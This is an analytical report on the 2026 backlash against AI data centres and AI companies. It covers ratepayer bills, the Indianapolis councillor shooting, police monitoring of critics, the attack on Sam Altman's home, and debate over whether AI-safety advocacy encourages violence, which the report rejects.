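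The House had electoral reasons to act. Both lead sponsors faced competitive races in November, and Republicans had argued for weeks over how to answer the backlash, according to *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026). In a survey from late August, 65 per cent said they would oppose an AI data centre in their community, as did 52 per cent of Republicans. President Trump was less sympathetic, saying that communities opposing data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor", as quoted in *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026).

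The states had already started making data centres pay. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners thought the federal bill would "largely reinforce" that change (cited in Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*).

### What came before the violence

In April 2026 someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor, and days later an attacker firebombed the home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (HSToday's *Violence Against AI Has Started, and It is Following a Familiar Pattern*). The table lists these attacks with the other main events to show whether the turn against data centres began after them, as it should have if they started it. Data Center Watch is the source for the early count of state bills and for the South Dakota laws, Roll Call for the federal steps, and the published auction results of PJM, the largest American grid operator, for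 the capacity price.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The price of generating capacity rises about ninefold in PJM's auction |
| April 2025 | States pass the last two laws that increase incentives |
| October 2025 | The Energy Department directs federal regulators to address grid connections for large users |
| November 2025 | Arsonists attack the data-centre site at Meudon, France |
| January–February 2026 | State legislators file more than 300 bills in six weeks |
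| March 2026 | South Dakota's governor signs two laws that make large data centres cover infrastructure costs |
| April 2026 | The Indianapolis shooting and the attack on Altman's home |
| June 2026 | A House committee approves the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 |
| August 2026 | Indianapolis adopts a moratorium |
| September 2026 | The House passes the Ratepayer Protection Act |

Legislators had therefore filed more than 300 bills before the first shot. Bernard's total for the 2026 legislatures was 473, which suggests that well over half of the bills came before the shot, although the two counts may define a data-centre bill differently. The earlier arson at Meudon is an unlikely cause, because the arsonists complained about surveillance and war, while the American bills deal with electricity costs, water and zoning.

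Electricity prices are a much better explanation. PJM's independent market monitor blamed data centres for much of the rise in the capacity price, which customers in the 13 states that PJM wholly or partly serves began paying in June 2025. Higher bills gave residents a reason to protest and legislators a reason to act even where nobody protested. Prices are therefore a confounder for both the lawful campaigns and the violence. The lawful campaigns are a stronger explanation for local decisions, because residents turned up to oppose particular projects and officials then had to vote on them.

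The number of blocked or delayed projects fell from 75 to 45 in the quarter that began with the April attacks. This is only slight evidence that the violence did not help opponents, because the total also depends on how many projects come up for a decision.

### The Indianapolis shooting

Ron Gibson, a Democrat on the Indianapolis City-County Council, backed a data centre that the company Metrobloks planned to build in his district. A photograph in *Indy council advances pause on data centers* (Weddle, 2026) shows that residents were protesting against it by January 2026. The Metropolitan Development Commission, which rules on land use, approved it on 1 April, according to Good Morning America.

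Early on 6 April somebody fired 13 rounds at Gibson's front door and left a note that read "No Data Centers" (WFYI's *Targeted shooting at home of Indy city-county councilor includes anti-data center message* (2026)). Mirror Indy reported that his eight-year-old son was at home but nobody was hurt. It is unclear from the note why the shooter opposed data centres. Security researcher Russell Lundberg observes in his HSToday article that the shooter could have been angry about a utility bill or could have held a much broader belief about AI.

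The shooting did not stop the project, and the city did not change its rules for more than four months. At the start of July, Indianapolis still had no regulations specifically for data centres (Anderson's *Data center rules proposal clears initial vote in Indianapolis* (2026)). On 1 July, opponents packed a hearing to demand a moratorium, but the commission refused and advanced a special zoning district instead (WIBC's *Indy Rejects Data Center Moratorium, Moves Zoning Plan Forward* (2026)).

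Nine days later, after months of protests at city meetings, the council's president, Maggie Lewis, said she would seek a moratorium (Anderson (2026), in *Indianapolis council president to ask for data center moratorium*). The commission was still approving projects, and on 15 July it voted 6–1 for a scaled-back campus that the company DC Blox wanted to build on the east side (Anderson (2026), in *East side data center wins approval, despite community opposition*).

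On 10 August the council voted 23–1 to halt new data centres until the end of 2027 (McDaniel, 2026, *Data Center Moratorium Moves Forward After Indy Council Vote*). Lewis said the pause would give the city time to assess their effect on water and utilities. The commission gave final approval on 19 August (Cassel, 2026, *New data centers temporarily banned in Marion County*). The moratorium exempts three data centres that the city had approved earlier in the year, so opponents won a pause on new projects but did not get Metrobloks cancelled.

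The timing of the Indianapolis decision fits lawful pressure better than fear. Frightened officials would probably have given way in April, yet the commission refused a moratorium in July and approved another campus two weeks later. Councillors also faced an election. In April organisers with the Black Church Coalition warned Gibson and others to expect a fight if they ignored their constituents, and by December challengers were campaigning against them (Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026)). Officials in New York and Cleveland also adopted pauses, so the Indianapolis decision can be explained without a special local cause.

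Fear may still have influenced individual councillors. Michael-Paul Hart, a Republican who wanted clear development standards instead, cast the only vote against the moratorium, so Gibson either voted for it or did not vote. He could have done either for reasons unrelated to the shooting.

The lawful campaign may still win more. On 2 December, *DC Blox pulls request for $113M in tax breaks* (Fenwick, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn its request, which left the future of its $2 billion campus unclear. DC Blox already has permission to build, so if it gives up the project, that will be a withdrawal.

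### Threats, arrests and police monitoring

Other local officials have received threats, and police have arrested residents at public meetings, according to *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026). Threats can drive officials out of office or make them afraid to vote as they think best. An arrest at a hearing may protect officials from a dangerous person, or it may remove somebody who spoke for too long. A national count of such arrests would be of little use unless it separated these two kinds.

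Some police were monitoring lawful critics before the shooting at Gibson's door. In December 2025 a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where police agencies share intelligence, warned that "domestic violent extremists" were probably interested in attacking data centres. Sledge and Biddle (2026) obtained the bulletin for *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*. The bulletin's evidence included a post about wanting to "burn down" data centres, a Facebook meme and references to an anti-robot movement in the novel *Dune*. The centre admitted it had no specific information about planned attacks in the area.

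The monitoring has a reasonable aim, since someone who intends to attack an official may threaten that person online first, and the shooting four months later showed that the danger was real. But the bulletin would have done little to protect Gibson, because it was about buildings around Philadelphia. It also treated "disruptive First Amendment activity" as a sign of extremism, although the First Amendment protects speech and peaceful protest. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer, objected that the critics were raising "legitimate, popular political concerns". Sixty-five per cent of Americans oppose a data centre in their community, so police can infer almost nothing about who is dangerous from a person's opposition.

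A separate official category for anti-technology extremism could help fill the gap in attack records that Lubrano describes, provided it covered only people who justify or plan violence. If police applied it as loosely as the Philadelphia centre applied "domestic violent extremists", it would put more lawful critics under suspicion. Fusion centres earlier issued warnings about opponents of the Keystone XL and Line 3 oil pipelines. In 2010 Pennsylvania's governor apologised after a state agency paid a private firm for reports on activist groups, including opponents of fracking.

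### The pipeline-protest laws

The pipeline conflicts also led to heavier penalties. In 2016 thousands of people camped near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota to oppose the Dakota Access oil pipeline. Most protested peacefully, but some blocked work or damaged equipment. The state raised its penalties for riot and trespass in February 2017, as police were clearing the last large camp. The pipeline began carrying oil a few months later.

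Oklahoma passed a broader law that May. It makes it a felony to trespass at a listed critical infrastructure site with intent to damage it or impede its operations, and anyone who does damage the site can face ten years in prison. A court can fine an organisation that conspired in the offence ten times as much as an individual. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative legislators, used the law as a template, and more than a dozen states have since passed similar laws. Louisiana added pipelines to its list of critical infrastructure in 2018. Deputies soon arrested opponents of the Bayou Bridge pipeline under that law, but in 2021 the district attorney declined to prosecute them.

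The reaction to data centres has been different so far. Bernard's survey of the 2026 bills mentions no new penalties for attacking or occupying data centres, although it might not include a general bill on trespass or infrastructure. Public opinion probably explains much of the difference. The pipeline laws spread mainly in states where the oil and gas industry was powerful and many voters supported it. A legislator who proposed special penalties for data-centre protesters would risk offending voters in both parties.

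Some of the older laws may apply even in states that do not list data centres. Their lists usually include power stations and substations, so a saboteur who cut the electricity to a data centre could face the heavier penalty. Being on an official list does not always mean harsher sentences. Britain classed data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, mainly so that the government could help operators prepare for and recover from cyberattacks and other disruptions.

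Supporters of heavier penalties can point to the Berlin blackout, because a sentence based on the cost of a damaged cable would ignore the harm to bystanders. This is a good argument for punishing sabotage that endangers the public, but not for making a sit-in a felony because it impedes operations. Firing into an occupied house was already a serious crime in Indiana, so Gibson's case does not show that police lacked a law to use.

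Penalties on organisations could also make violence more likely. Lundberg argues that organisations usually prevent violence, at least at first, because they give people lawful ways to pursue a grievance and leaders with a stake in keeping protest legal. His example is a union of 28,000 New York taxi and rideshare drivers, which used political pressure against driverless taxis and attacked nothing. Lawful options don't always prevent violence. Residents of Indianapolis had them, and somebody still fired at Gibson's house. But a group that could face a ruinous fine over one member's trespass might stop organising protests, leaving nobody to restrain its angriest members.

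## AI safety groups and political violence

AI safety advocates campaign for limits on AI because they fear it could cause severe harm or even human extinction. Most of them lobby governments, publish research or hold small legal protests. In April 2026 a man who had written about the same fear allegedly tried to kill the head of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Critics blamed the advocates' warnings, and the advocates replied that they had always opposed violence.

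### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April, an attacker threw a firebomb at two neighbouring houses in San Francisco that belong to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. It set a gate alight but injured nobody. At about 5 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff heard him say that he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside, and police arrested him there. An FBI agent gave this account under oath in *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026).

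Officers found a three-part document on him. In the first part, "Your Last Warning", he apparently wrote that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and that he had to "lead by example" if he wanted others to kill. He listed names and addresses that seemed to belong to chief executives, board members and investors of AI companies. The second part discussed "our impending extinction", and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived. The complaint mentions no demand for a new law or policy, so the attack does not look like an attempt to win a restriction on AI.

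Moreno-Gama faces state and federal prosecutions. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the attempted murder counts, attempted arson and several other state charges, which together carry 19 years to life in prison (Newsday, 2026). The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. The region's chief federal prosecutor said in the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials.

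Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he has autism and was suffering from acute psychosis, and called the case "a property crime, at best", according to Fox News. State prosecutors say he travelled from Texas with weapons and a list of targets. Both accounts may be right, since a person with psychosis can still make plans.

Ward also said that he had been "publicly advocating for peaceful measures" against the dangers of AI. This is harder to accept, because KRDO reported that months before the attack he had talked online with the hosts of a podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs". He was referring to Luigi Mangione, whom prosecutors accuse of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

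In June police were looking for a possible accomplice, a woman who had phoned his hotel to request a late checkout (Maxwell (2026), *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*). Such a call is weak evidence of a plot. On 8 July a state court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but Ward was not seeking it for now. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, at which prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)).

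### His contact with campaign groups

Moreno-Gama had joined the online forums of PauseAI and Stop AI. PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in the Netherlands in May 2023, wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had both been involved in PauseAI, started Stop AI in 2024.

PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that the suspect joined its public Discord server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. In December 2025 he wrote on the server, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act."

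Stop AI said that he had joined its forum, introduced himself and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he stopped posting, several months before the attack.

Both groups had good reason to play down their connection to the attacker. But investigators can check PauseAI's account against Discord's records, and PauseAI made the embarrassing admission that one of its moderators began deleting the attacker's messages after the attack, stopping only when the group realised they might matter to an investigation. There is no public evidence that either group encouraged or helped him.

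The suspect in the attack on Sam Altman used the alias "Butlerian Jihadist" on Discord, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could 'Lead to Human Extinction'*. The alias refers to the war against thinking machines in *Dune*, a novel also mentioned in the Philadelphia police bulletin about data centres. Such references would still be a poor warning sign, because far more people joke about *Dune* than attack anyone.

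### Threats to other people who work on AI

Five months before the attack, OpenAI told employees at its San Francisco headquarters to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner was threatening to go to several of the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. At least one researcher who campaigns on AI risk phoned AI companies to warn their security teams about him. Stop AI says it removed both of its founders in 2025.

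Kirchner's case is more awkward for the movement than Moreno-Gama's because Kirchner helped found a campaign group, whereas Moreno-Gama had only posted on forums. But Kirchner is not known to have attacked anyone at OpenAI, and the people who had worked with him condemned what he allegedly said.

Moreno-Gama's document listed names and addresses, which extended the threat to other companies. A judge ordered him to stay away from Altman, OpenAI and other AI executives if he is ever released, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. In July, Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026) reported that violent threats against AI companies were rising and had begun to lead to security incidents.

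Less prominent people are also at risk. Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, points out that attackers have threatened academics and researchers at least since Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose one-man campaign against technology lasted from 1978 to 1996. After the attack on Altman's home, Lubrano found online comments that sympathised with the attacker, including one that read "this should be a nightly occurrence".

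Lubrano treats the attack as part of a long rise in anti-technology extremism, whose ultimate goal he defines as eradicating technology. Moreno-Gama may not fit that definition, because the published extracts from his writings are about AI and the people who build it, not technology in general. This affects how governments might respond, since a strict enough rule on AI might reassure someone who fears extinction but could not satisfy someone who wants to abolish all technology.

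### Where the groups differ on breaking the law

The main groups all condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, CEO of the Future of Life Institute, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026), published the same day. The institute campaigns on the risks of AI and is PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI condemned "all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and Stop AI said its current leaders were "deeply committed to nonviolence".

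The groups disagree about civil disobedience. PauseAI does not allow its members to do anything illegal. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organisation PauseAI US, told Goldman that she had "kicked out" Stop AI's founders because they wanted to break the law. Reichstadter later went to jail for allegedly defying a judge's order to keep away from OpenAI. In November 2025 a member of Stop AI's defence team served Altman with a subpoena on a theatre stage. Stop AI was using a court case to draw attention to AI, much as anti-nuclear defendants used their trials in the 1970s.

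Other activists have looked for tactics that are lawful but hard to ignore. Michael Trazzi went on hunger strike for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices. He told Transformer, in *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company, and that campaigners have to come back every day and be "actually annoying". The writer Anton Leicht had warned in 2025 that popular campaigning would risk linking "reasonable AI safety organisations" with "perceived crackpot protesters".

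PauseAI's rule protects it from some of that risk, and the group probably gives up little practical leverage by following it. The farmers at Wyhl stopped construction by occupying the site where the reactors were to be built. Blocking the door of an AI company's office interrupts very little of its computing, which takes place in data centres elsewhere. An office blockade can win publicity, but it can't easily cause the kind of delay that hurt nuclear projects.

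On 10 August 2026 more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of the Washington building where OpenAI has its lobbying office. They stayed for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026). The climate group Sunrise Movement and QuitGPT, a group opposed to AI, organised the protest. One student complained about jobs, drinking water and the technology industry's money in elections, and some held signs that read "OpenAI bought my Senator".

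None of the demands that Wilkins reports was about extinction, and neither PauseAI nor Stop AI organised the occupation. Safety advocates may still share the blame for such actions if the public sees all protesters against AI companies as one movement. The occupation is not known to have changed OpenAI's lobbying or any law.

### Does talk of extinction invite violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, argues that apocalyptic language can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. She accepts that Elmore has never advocated violence. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, whose office is prosecuting Moreno-Gama, made a similar but more cautious point when she asked the country to reflect on the "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

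Their argument has some merit. Somebody who believes a company is about to kill everyone can see almost any act that might stop it as self-defence. A speaker who repeats such a claim to millions of people should also expect a few of them to be unstable.

Advocates reply that a true warning is not incitement, and under American law they are right. The Supreme Court's 1969 test treats speech as incitement only if it is intended and likely to cause imminent lawless action. Saying that AI could end humanity falls far short of that. But lawful speech can still be careless, so the legal test does not settle who bears moral responsibility.

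The answer depends much more on whether the warning is true. If the danger is real, silence would put far more people at risk than an occasional attacker does. If it is not, the advocates' main fault is being wrong. Somebody therefore has to examine the evidence about AI. When English Nature warned about the effects of GM crops on wildlife, British ministers tested the warning even though saboteurs were destroying the same crops.

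People inside the AI companies have given the same warning. In May 2023, Altman signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If such statements count as incitement, he helped incite the attack on his own home. According to eWeek, he said after the attack that fear of AI was justified.

Fear of extinction is a reason for violence only if violence would reduce the danger. Many advocates think it would increase the danger by discrediting them and giving governments an excuse for a crackdown. The more these advocates believe is at stake, the more reason they have to avoid violence. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 20 per cent without an international treaty and 10 per cent with one, and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of getting the treaty. The overall risk is then 19 per cent. If an attack cuts the chance of a treaty to 9 per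 cent, the risk rises to 19.1 per cent, which among eight billion people amounts to eight million more expected deaths.

This reasoning would support violence if attacks made a treaty more likely, so it cannot replace a moral objection to killing people. PauseAI makes that objection directly, saying that everyone deserves to be safe, including Altman and his family. The critics have a stronger case when they point to frightened or psychotic people, who may not follow either argument.

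There is little evidence on whether the warnings caused the attack. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, and Kirchner led a group that campaigned against superintelligent AI. But Moreno-Gama may have been psychotic, and someone in that state might have fixed on a different fear. He was also reportedly inspired by Mangione, who had nothing to do with AI. Many of the people who attacked data centres and research institutes in Europe were angry about war and surveillance, so people can turn to violence against AI without fearing extinction. Nobody has compared how often people with and without that fear turn violent. Talk of extinction probably influenced Moreno-Gama's choice of target, but it is unknown whether it made him violent.

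Claims about timing may be more dangerous than claims about extinction, because a person who thinks only months remain has little reason to wait for a law. Weiss-Blatt cites a 2024 documentary, *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, which she says shows Elmore urging activists to understand how little time may be left. Moreno-Gama's phrase "close to midnight" resembles the title, although people have used midnight as an image of catastrophe since the Doomsday Clock of 1947. Advocates could be careful about dates and say how uncertain they are without softening their claim about the risk.

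Some advocates also argue that their groups prevent violence. PauseAI says that the alternative to organised, peaceful movements is "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's five leaders, said that organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Moreno-Gama had found both groups and allegedly attacked anyway, so a peaceful outlet is not always enough. His case is weak evidence of how many others the groups have restrained, and there is no way to count any attacks they prevented.

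### Yudkowsky's call for enforcement by governments

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for two decades, is the advocate critics most often accuse of encouraging violence. In a March 2023 TIME essay, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on training the largest AI systems. He wanted governments to track the chips used for such training and to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even if that risked war with a country that had not agreed to the ban.

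Many critics summarised Yudkowsky's essay as a call to bomb data centres. He replied within days that they had presented a call for law as a call for violence. He argued that every law ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been honest about the force that enforcing this one might require.

He is right that government enforcement differs from private violence. A government can announce a rule in advance and apply it to every company, and companies can avoid force by obeying it. Someone who firebombs an executive's house offers no such choice and leaves every other company free to carry on. People can therefore want the police to close an illegal factory without wanting its neighbours to burn it down.

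The critics' better argument is that a reader who accepts that a data centre is worth an airstrike, and sees no state preparing one, might act alone. Yudkowsky's own reasoning rules this out, because only states could stop AI development everywhere, but a reader may forget the treaty and remember only the airstrike. There is no sign that this happened in Moreno-Gama's case, and the complaint does not mention Yudkowsky or his essay.

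The risk of war between nuclear powers is a serious reason to reject the proposal as foreign policy, but it does not make the essay incitement.

### Did the advocates lose standing?

No known poll has measured trust in these groups both before and after April 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that most Americans were already pessimistic about AI at the time of the attack, but generally because of more immediate concerns, such as automation at work or harm to human relationships. Support for limits on AI could therefore stay high even if the public came to distrust the people who warn of extinction.

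There is little sign of damage to funding or access. The Future of Life Institute is not known to have withdrawn its support from PauseAI. Elmore was on her way to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She complained to Goldman of "being really smeared" and of having to keep answering questions about a stranger, but did not say that anyone had cancelled a meeting. Her account would not show whether lawmakers had quietly become more reluctant to meet advocates.

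Opponents used the attack against AI safety groups. PauseAI noticed "a handful of commentators" who called the wider movement dangerous or extremist. But the campaign against AI regulation was already large. In August 2025 investors and an OpenAI executive had backed Leading the Future, a network of political funds with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI, according to Transformer. President Trump had also revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, and the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI law. These defeats for safety advocates came before the attack, so it could not have caused them.

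AI companies may also be treating activists with more suspicion. In September, Krištopaitytė (2026) reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* that the company, one of OpenAI's main rivals, listed activism as a "global threat". Anthropic has reason to worry about its staff's safety after Kirchner's alleged threats and the list of addresses in Moreno-Gama's document. Either the attack or the earlier threats could have prompted the surveillance system.

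"Activism" is far too broad for that purpose, as it was for the Philadelphia police. It would cover both Reichstadter's hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters and a threat to kill someone. Monitoring on that scale could also make the staff less safe. Companies learned about Kirchner partly because a campaigner phoned them, and campaigners who expect companies to keep files on them may be less willing to call. Nottingham's town clerk had a similar worry about his informers in 1812.

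Militants had mixed effects on earlier moderates. Gravenor Henson remained under suspicion even though he criticised machine-breaking, and ETA's killings helped to break up the peaceful Basque anti-nuclear movement. Moderates in the Texas women's movement, however, gained by distancing themselves from radicals.

Insulate Britain is the most encouraging case for moderates. Its road blockades made the group less popular, but researchers at Social Change Lab credit it with drawing far more attention to home insulation. Transformer reports that more moderate groups then gained influence, which led to real policy changes. But Insulate Britain only blocked roads, and the militants in the experiments on radical flanks did nothing worse than throw stones and bottles at cars. An attempted murder is closer to what ETA did, although ETA was an organisation that killed repeatedly and Moreno-Gama appears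 to have acted alone.

AI safety groups have one clear advantage over the Basque movement because none of them defended the attack. But they are little known, so the public can easily confuse them. The headline of Goldman's article called PauseAI and Stop AI "the anti-AI groups facing questions", although PauseAI had expelled Stop AI's founders for wanting to break the law. Elmore expects the public to learn the difference as AI becomes a bigger political issue. That would be much harder after a second attack, especially if the attacker had helped to lead one of the groups, as Kirchner had.
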